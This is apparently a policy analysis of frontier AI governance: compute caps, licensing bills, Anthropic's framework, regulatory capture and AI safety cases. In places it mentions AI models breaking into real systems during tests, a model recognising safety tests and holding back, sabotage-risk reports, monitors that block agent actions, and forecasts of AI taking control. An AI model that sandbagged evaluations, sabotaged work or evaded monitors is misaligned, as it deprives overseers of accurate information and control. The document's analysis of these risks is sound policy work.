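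Even the MIRI draft would require close examination of developers for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run could start, the international body would receive an estimate of the compute and supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the facility, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer was using only techniques on an approved list.

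During training, the international body could also ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behavior. After training, it could require that its own staff test the model. No state law in force today gives officials routine access to code or training data.

This kind of examination is narrower than developer oversight because inspectors would mainly want to know what the developer was training and what the model could do. They would see the code and test the model themselves, so they would have less need to judge the company's internal culture or its process for approving releases. A cap could thus remove much of the need to trust a developer's honesty, but it would still require people who can read training code and recognize a dangerous result.

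A cap might also require inspecting a great many runs, so a government that chose one because it was short of examiners could end up needing more of them. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10²² FLOP would have cost about $7,000, which universities and small startups can afford. The draft would reduce the number of cases by letting the international body approve some safe kinds of work by default, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

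### Where danger begins

The proposals differ so much partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The MIRI draft gives this uncertainty as a reason to set the cap low. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI expected models of that size to be safe with the training methods of the time, and wanted some margin in case methods improved.

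That margin shrinks as the compute needed for a given result falls. If the need falls threefold each year, a cap set at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model needs would stop being safe after about two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A government could track a steady decline and lower its cap in time, but a single discovery of that size might come without warning.

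Better training methods could make a cap fail, and Barnett considers this among the hardest failures to reverse, because governments can't make researchers forget a technique. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

Governments would also need evidence beyond compute records to know whether a cap was still low enough. A run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP looks much the same in a chip log whether it produces a harmless model or one that can help design a weapon. The MIRI draft's tests of finished models are meant to provide this evidence and would help governments decide whether to lower the cap. The premise that governments know where danger begins therefore depends on examining at least some models.

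### Models that already exist

A cap on training does not restrict models that companies trained before it took effect. The MIRI draft counts between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone could download. The draft would let people keep using them and would forbid only large amounts of further training. That is reasonable if no existing model is dangerous enough to need restricting, as MIRI believed when it wrote the draft in 2025.

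The assumption gets weaker the longer governments wait. OpenAI's preliminary warning about Astra's cybersecurity abilities came nine months after the draft. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold differs from MIRI's idea of a catastrophic danger, but a government that capped compute the day after the warning would still have needed to know how OpenAI was protecting the model and who could use it.

A company could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a foreign government. Barnett points out that developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and that the weights of the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett concludes that the company would have to remain under surveillance, and that even this might start too late.

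Barnett's definition of a dangerous model makes this even harder. It includes models that can greatly speed up AI research, since someone could use them to build a more harmful successor. It also includes models that someone could modify to do either kind of harm. A model could meet the definition without having hurt anyone, and officials would probably have to test it to find out whether it does.

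### Danger from use

People can also do harm with a permitted model, or the model can do harm by itself, without any new training. The seven test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems involved no training and used at most about 80 chip-days of computing. At 40% efficiency on H100s, that is less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the amount at which MIRI would start to monitor training.

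A low enough cap might have prevented those incidents by keeping the models from being trained. Anthropic hasn't published the compute it used to train them, but frontier models of 2026 almost certainly exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Supporters of a cap can fairly cite the incidents as examples of what happens without one, but the argument applies only to models that developers haven't yet trained. Once a model exists, its behavior depends on the safeguards around it and the tasks people give it.

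The caps on computing speed proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would help somewhat, because they would limit inference as well as training. A company limited to the speed of 10,000 H100s could not run as many copies of a model at once as a company with a million. It could still run many, since each copy needs only a few chips.

Barnett describes two ways to control dangerous inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, but they would need to see some of what users ask and what the model answers, which compute records don't include. Or they could make sure that chips run only approved models, but someone would first have to establish that those models were safe. Barnett thinks that containing a dangerous model in these ways may be prohibitively difficult, and that governments would do far better to prevent its training.

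Many AI companies already check users' requests for signs of misuse. The MIRI draft mentions these checks as a possible starting point but says it is unclear how comprehensive they are. A government that relied on them would again have to judge how carefully each company carried them out.

### Keeping a cap effective

Supporters of a cap have replies to all of these problems and are fairly open about the drawbacks. The simplest reply is to lower the cap as training methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the international body could do this at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Each reduction would forbid more ordinary work and bring smaller clusters under the rules. The draft sets the limit at 16 H100s partly on the expectation that lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce.

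Another reply is to restrict research to slow the improvement of training methods. The draft would prohibit or control work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. It would allow research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. MIRI calls research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but sees no alternative, because AI could keep improving through better methods if only compute were limited.

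Enforcing those restrictions would mean examining people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, and estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them. It also suggests placing US and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations, including some that used to do AI research. An agreement that was supposed to make examining developers less important could therefore put foreign auditors in former developers' offices. These measures would lose much of their value if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, as Barnett warns.

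Governments could also extend monitoring from training to inference and from large clusters to small ones. This would address more of the danger from existing models but increasingly intrude on privacy. The MIRI draft rejects the furthest extension, monitoring consumer computers, as morally undesirable even if it were possible. The plan therefore depends on research restrictions to keep dangerous training from becoming possible on ordinary computers.

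The draft also lists wider drawbacks. The world would miss out on some benefits of more advanced AI, and the United States would lose its lead. Companies and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and governments might abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks the alternative is worse. The draft cites a view, common among experts, that future AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and argues that no government should accept even that risk.

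Whether the drawbacks of compute limits are worth accepting depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and how well examining developers works. Better chip monitoring would do little to settle either question.

### Nuclear material and nuclear safety

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear practice, where monitoring and safety are separate jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from power plants to build such weapons. This work, known as safeguards, covers more than 700 declared facilities. According to the MIRI draft, the agency uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, along with inspectors, to help track the material.

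Operating a plant safely is separate from safeguards, and national regulators are mainly responsible for overseeing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Operators also have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. An operator could account for every gram of its uranium and still neglect its cooling system, and no government treats a good safeguards record as a reason to stop inspecting for safety.

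The comparison with nuclear material works well for chips, which are also physical objects that inspectors can count. Their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 companies make each type of equipment covered by international nuclear export controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A complete register of chips would also have gaps similar to those in a safeguards record. For example, it would not show whether a developer tests its models properly.

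The comparison between compute and plutonium is weaker when it comes to how much is dangerous. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold every year. Inspectors can also account for plutonium because nobody can copy it, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place and the chip count unchanged. The same chips can also switch from harmless work to forbidden training with no physical change that an inspector could measure later.

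Nuclear practice can separate safeguards from safety inspections because they address different dangers. Safeguards target a government that secretly wants a bomb, and safety inspections target an operator that might cause an accident. MIRI mainly fears that a company with peaceful intentions will build a superintelligence it cannot control. In that case, the forbidden activity and the accident would be the same event, so a cap that stopped the training would also prevent the accident. This favors the replacement argument, but only for the danger MIRI worries about most, because a cap would not stop a company from handling a permitted model carelessly.

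AI oversight may also need a different standard of success from nuclear monitoring. Ansari recommends that monitoring hardware follow the IAEA's approach, in which tampering doesn't have to be impossible as long as it leaves evidence. That works when governments have time to respond. The MIRI draft observes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it considers the creation of a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If that is right, evidence of a violation would be of little use once training had finished.

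### Support for full replacement

The authors discussed here defend replacing the examination of developers with compute monitoring only as part of a cap or a halt, and even then they keep some examination. None argues that governments could let frontier training continue and rely on monitoring instead of examination. Much of the detailed case for replacement comes from one institute, since Barnett and Scher helped write the MIRI draft as well as their own papers.

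Barnett wants governments to make developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and hardware stocks, and to protect employees who report problems. Other options include outside audits, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Governments would need this information to know when to impose a cap, ideally before anyone trained a dangerous model. Barnett warns that without it, a company could train and release such a model before officials knew it existed.

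Governments would need to examine developers again when a halt ended. Barnett and Scher want a halt to last until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk, and they acknowledge that a halt is not a complete strategy. The MIRI draft suggests that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include broad agreement that safety methods work and an internationally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. Officials could not confirm either condition by counting chips.

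Belfield would use control over compute to strengthen the examination of developers. Companies that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for frontier training, and countries without a certified system for regulating developers could not import the most advanced chips.

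## Licences and powers to block, joined to compute-based identification

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Several proposals combine licensing with compute monitoring. An authority would use records of chips and training runs to identify which developers need permission, and whether they get it would depend on an examination. Other proposals would let developers go ahead by default but give the government power to block a model that looks too dangerous.

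### From a chip order to a sanction

A full version of this regime has five steps, and compute does most of its work in the first:

| Step | What compute contributes | What must come from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Chip sales, cloud bills and power use show who could be training a large model | The purpose and planned size of the run, and sometimes revenue or research spending |
| Register | A figure to compare with the compute the developer declares | Sources of data, test results, known abilities and risks |
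| Review | Very little beyond the scale of the run | Access to the model, the staff and the security plans |
| Permit or refuse | Nothing, unless the law also sets a compute cap | Evidence that the risk is acceptable |
| Sanction | A way to withhold chips and to check that a halted run has stopped | Documents, incident reports or testimony that show the breach |

Compute-based identification can come too late for an authority that wants to decide before training starts. On the 30,000 H100s of the earlier example, a training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 10 days. If the cloud provider reported its customers' usage once a month, the run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the first report. The authority therefore needs advance notice from the developer. A large chip order might alert it months earlier, but the buyer may only want the chips to run chatbots. In licensing, compute records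 are most useful for catching a developer that failed to apply for a required licence.

### The early licensing proposals

Anderljung and colleagues set out much of this regime in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and enforcement, possibly through licences.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework under which companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would check their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would need a license to release it.

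Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not make release depend on passing the tests. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, which Congress has not passed.

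### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield's plan would make chip access depend on oversight, which would increase in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one. Eventually the runs might need approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. A regulator would decide again before a model's release, and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

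Auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers to help them find developers that had not applied for a licence. They might also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing. The government could halt runs that broke the rules and penalize both the developer and the data center.

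The plan relies on the leverage that chips give a government. The newest chips are in short supply and a developer needs many of them, so a company that refused oversight would fall behind. This would work slowly against a company such as OpenAI, which already has access to far more chips than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. To stop its next run, the government would have to order its cloud providers to cut off its access. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large clusters.

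### Registration before permission

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would have governments gather information about frontier models first and leave requiring permission for later. Governments mostly know what companies have chosen to disclose about these models, which is a poor basis for deciding what to forbid. Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly therefore proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country.

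They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time, to mark the limit of the government's knowledge. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs, whereas many compute caps fail because they depend on that figure.

A developer would disclose its model's training compute and parameter count, the amount and sources of the training data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, but could face penalties for fraud or omissions. The registry would keep the information confidential.

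An official could check the declared compute against the model's size and training data, using the rule of thumb described earlier, and against the cloud provider's bills. No similar calculation can check the developer's account of its tests and risks.

Hadfield would make commercial buyers responsible for much of the enforcement. They would have to verify that a model was registered, as employers verify that a new employee may legally work. The government could then take a model off the market quickly by suspending its registration, perhaps with the help of software that checks the registration each time a customer uses the model. So a registry that requires no prior permission can still give the government the power to block a model. That power is weaker when a developer uses its own model, because no buyer is there to check the registration.

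### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover a developer that meets both of these tests:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending option would bring in well-funded startups with little revenue, and the compute threshold is one tenth of the states'. The company in the earlier worked example, which had no duties under the state laws, would be covered if more than $500 million of its $600 million in revenue came from AI.

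The financial test would usually decide which companies are covered, because any AI company with $500 million in revenue could afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An agency would settle most doubtful cases by checking a company's accounts rather than counting its chips. The framework places obligations only on developers, so chip makers and cloud providers would not have to report large runs. The agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

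A covered developer would have these duties:

1. It tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
2. It publishes a safety framework, follows it, and certifies each year that it has done so.
3. It publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and test results, when it releases a model that is materially more capable or less protected than its earlier ones. At least every six months, it also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models.
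4. It reports critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days.
5. Within six months of the law's enactment, it begins to work regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator can use the company's most capable models, read the unredacted risk report and ask questions, and then publishes a review that says whether it disagrees with the company.
6. It protects its weights and training systems against outsiders and its own staff, tests those defenses regularly, and tells the agency what kinds of weakness it found.

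Developers would face fines for skipping tests, failing to publish a safety framework or not reporting incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and a developer's worldwide revenue. The law would also forbid misleading statements and protect employees who report problems.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to block. It says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of very dangerous models, but offers policymakers a set of options instead of a single design. In the main one, an agency could act on four grounds:

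- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies rather than impose them based on its own assessment of the risk.

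A developer that has met its obligations can release a model without anyone's approval, so this is not a licence. The last safeguard would make the outside evaluator very powerful. If the company and its evaluator both judged a dangerous model to be safe, the agency could question the evaluator's independence or access, but not the conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the framework the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay compares frontier models to airplanes, which regulators test and can ground. Amodei had favored transparency laws when the risks were less clear, but by 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. The essay adds that governments may need stronger measures if AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes.

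### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version combined compute and money in three tiers, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
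|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and an entry in a public registry |
| Very large (about five companies) | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

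Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. But the bill gave officials no funding and no power to demand documents. Only the verification organizations, which would have monitored the very large companies, had a duty to alert the Secretary. For companies in the lower tiers, officials would have depended on what those companies chose to put in their incident reports.

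By December, Trahan had revised the bill, and there were two stronger ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing law, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
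- The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against federal standards before either internal or public use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release.
- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on outside verification organizations.

Other members of Congress want narrower emergency powers. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

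None of this is close to becoming law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for slowing frontier development in August 2026. None would require a permit for each training run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists:

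1. A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable.
2. Minimum shares of compute for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for published safety research (perhaps 25%), which would leave little for building stronger models.
3. A rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps those trained at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research.
4. A ceiling on the risk a company may create, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

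The risk ceiling is the nearest to a license, since a company above it would have to change its plans or stop. The group gives an example of how a government might set the number. Suppose development at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Suppose also that careful regulation could cut this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the 40% would be spread over 54 company-months:

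1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.9%

Each company could therefore create a risk of roughly 1% a month. The group calls this enormously high by the standards of other industries, and offers the inputs only as an illustration. Much would depend on the assessors, who would have to tell a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2% with no past takeovers to learn from and no help from chip records.

The group thinks a well-run risk ceiling is the best of the four options, but would start with the simpler ones because auditors can check shares of compute and training dates more objectively.

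### Amodei's November principles

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes several of these proposals. Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

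Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can add to, and says that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

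The wording Lifland quotes refers to "frontier AI companies" and a "new frontier model" but includes no threshold for either, in compute or in money, and no method for finding a company that has not come forward. A legislature could borrow the tests in Anthropic's June framework, but identification matters more under the November principles because their duty begins with training, when the public may not know that the model exists. The June framework deals mostly with models that a company has deployed, and a public release is hard to miss. Cloud and power records could reveal that a large run had started without a risk assessment, so compute monitoring would be more useful under the November principles than under the June framework.

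The speed limit would be harder to monitor. Records might show when a training run ended, which would start the 60 days, but not whether engineers used the new model for research on day 20.

### Regulatory capture

Anthropic would have to follow the rules it proposes, but critics suspect that it would also benefit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei means well but argues that the September proposals all favor Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has. The concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or the people who enforce them.

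Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them in banks and backs them with large fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works among Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

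Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of capture. The company's June framework includes measures that would help with evaluators: a common fund to pay them, waiting periods before they can join a developer, government ratings of their work, and random assignment in important cases. The November principles would also make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which answers Karpf's point about legal force, but neither document would remove the difference in pay.

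In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied advocacy groups (ARI, 2026) ask for a more direct remedy, in which the government, not the companies, sets binding standards and independent audits are mandatory. Developers would no longer define acceptable risk, but they could still lobby over the standards and be the main source of people who understand them.

Licensing can also protect large companies from new competitors, who have fewer lawyers and less experience with regulators. A financial test reduces this problem by exempting small developers. Keeping the rules secret makes it worse. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported discontent among smaller companies that could not see the federal government's rules. A published compute threshold is at least the same for everyone, and companies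 can work out for themselves whether they exceed it.

### Too few experts

A government can pass a licensing law much faster than it can hire people to judge applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Without a deadline, a shortage of either would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

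One reply is to license private evaluators. In what Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call a regulatory market, the government chooses an outcome, such as no increase in the risk of a biological attack. Private firms then compete to turn this into specific tests, and the government licenses and supervises the firms. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the FRONTIER Act's verification organizations on similar grounds, arguing that funding CAISI would not be enough because the necessary tests don't exist yet.

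Private firms can pay more than a government and may invent tests faster. But officials would have to recognize a bad evaluator, which takes much of the expertise needed to do the evaluations. Evaluators that compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient. Hadfield's registry seems a better starting point for an inexperienced government, because officials could learn from the disclosures before they had to approve or refuse anything.

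### Political abuse

A government that can refuse permission can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. This risk is now real in the United States, where an informal kind of licensing appeared in the summer of 2026. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, the administration cleared the model for broad release.

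Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to the market worldwide on July 1, after agreeing to strengthen the model's filters and work with officials on security. Only some US organizations regained access to its more powerful Mythos 5. The government may have had good security reasons for all of these decisions, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it treated the two companies alike.

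Supporters of formal licensing can argue from this history that a statute would at least specify the grounds for refusal and allow an appeal. Anthropic's framework includes court review and a duty to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would likewise require the government to go through the courts to block development, internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire unless the Secretary made a new finding.

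The drawback of these protections is that a court may take weeks to rule on a model that is already in use. Anthropic suggests fast-tracking cases, or using temporary orders that lapse if a court doesn't uphold them. Procedure also can't remove the need for judgment. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still rather give a government the power to block than leave the decision to companies that weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

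Compute-based rules are harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit would apply equally to every frontier company, and that officials who let a favored company exceed it would leave clearer evidence than an assessor who gave the company a generous risk estimate. A government with a record of favoritism might therefore do better with a cruder rule. Compute-based identification gives some of the same protection, because officials would find it harder to choose who has to apply, though they could still judge an application unfairly.

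### Models that no one has released

A licence to release a model does not cover the period before release, when the developer's staff may already be using it. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed an incident with a research model that the public had never seen. Someone could steal such a model, or its developer could use it to build a more capable one, even if the developer never applied for a licence.

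The proposals differ widely on this point:

| Proposal | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|
| Hadfield's registry | Registration begins with deployment, and Hadfield leaves purely internal use as an open question |
| Anthropic's June framework | Risk reports must consider it, but the blocking options concern deployed models |
| MONITOR Act | Approval comes before release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Yes, through emergency orders |
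| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, with tests before internal deployment |
| Amodei's November principles | Yes, with risk assessments, a waiting period and a power to block |

Requiring approval before training, as Belfield proposes, would close the gap earliest. But there is no model to test at that stage, so the regulator would have to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities. In a second review before internal use, the regulator could use real test results. That review would also slow companies down at the point where they compete hardest, which is one reason to expect them to resist it.

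For some supporters, the delay is part of the purpose. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day period would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The company's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued. These estimates are medians from the group's own forecasting model, and each has a wide range.

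Compute records are little help in enforcement here because they don't distinguish internal use from work for customers. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which would require access to the company's internal systems.

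## Safety cases and audits for what compute cannot show

A regulator that has found the right developers still needs a way to judge what they say about their models. AI proposals often borrow two methods from other industries. In a safety case, the developer explains in writing why a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an audit, outsiders check the developer's practices and claims. A safety case makes an audit easier because it gives the auditors a written argument to examine critically.

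### The parts of a safety case

Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways wrote safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this reactor is acceptably safe to run for the next ten years". The operator argues for it by breaking it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. The main claim also specifies the setting in which the system will be used. For example, a case for running a model on the developer's own servers would not cover publishing the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. The burden of proof falls on the developer, so a regulator can reject a weak case without proving that the system is dangerous.

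Several papers adapted the method to AI in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer might use into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or someone using it, tried.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could get past those measures, but it will behave as its developer intends.
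- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

The inability argument is the easiest of these to test, but developers can no longer use it once their models become capable enough. OpenAI could hardly make this argument about Astra and cyberattacks after warning that the model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold.

Another 2024 paper, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and presents the model's failures on those tasks as evidence. A reviewer would ask whether the tasks are as hard as the attacks, and whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

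The same structure works on a much smaller scale. Researchers at the evaluator METR built a monitor that checks, and can block, each action an AI agent takes during a test. In September 2026 they published the claims that would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the company can't argue inability and has to rely on its safeguards. Its main claim is that customers can use the model on the company's servers for six months without significantly raising the chance of a biological attack. A short version of the case might look like this:

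| Supporting claim | Evidence | A reviewer's doubt | Can a compute record support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ended before the safety tests began | Training logs and cloud bills | Did the company make a small change afterward? | **Yes, in part** |
| The tests brought out everything the model can do | Results from experts who tried to get the most out of it | Did the model recognize the tests and hold back? | No |
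| The filter stops nearly all dangerous requests | 300 attempts by outside testers, all blocked | Were the testers as skilled as a real attacker? | No |
| The company quickly bans people who keep trying | Records of past bans | Can a banned user open a new account? | No |
| A thief could not copy the weights | Results of staged break-ins | Did anyone test what an employee could do? | No |
| The company will withdraw the model if any of this changes | A written procedure and a rehearsal | Who can overrule it? | No |

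A cloud provider's bills could partly support the claim about training dates. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, they would show about 870,000 chip-days on one cluster, ending before the tests. But a short round of further training can change how a model behaves while using too little compute to stand out in the bills.

The other five claims need evidence from inside the company, and the claim about the filter shows how much work a reviewer may have to do on a single line. A record of 300 blocked attempts out of 300 sounds reassuring. By a standard statistical rule, though, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who could keep trying at that rate would have a good chance of getting through:

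- With 100 attempts: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
- With 5 attempts: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

So the filter is adequate only if the company bans attackers after a few attempts. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success and that real attackers are no better than the testers. A reviewer would question both assumptions.

Doubts also add up across the case. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the claims were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A regulator might find that too low when the risk is a biological weapon, even though no single claim looks weak.

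A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the case as paperwork. The usual remedy is a reviewer with the access and the motive to find mistakes.

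### Cases that outsiders have reviewed

The closest public examples in AI are Anthropic's risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. In its summer 2025 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions the models take by themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the claim to cover future models within a stated range, and that it shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

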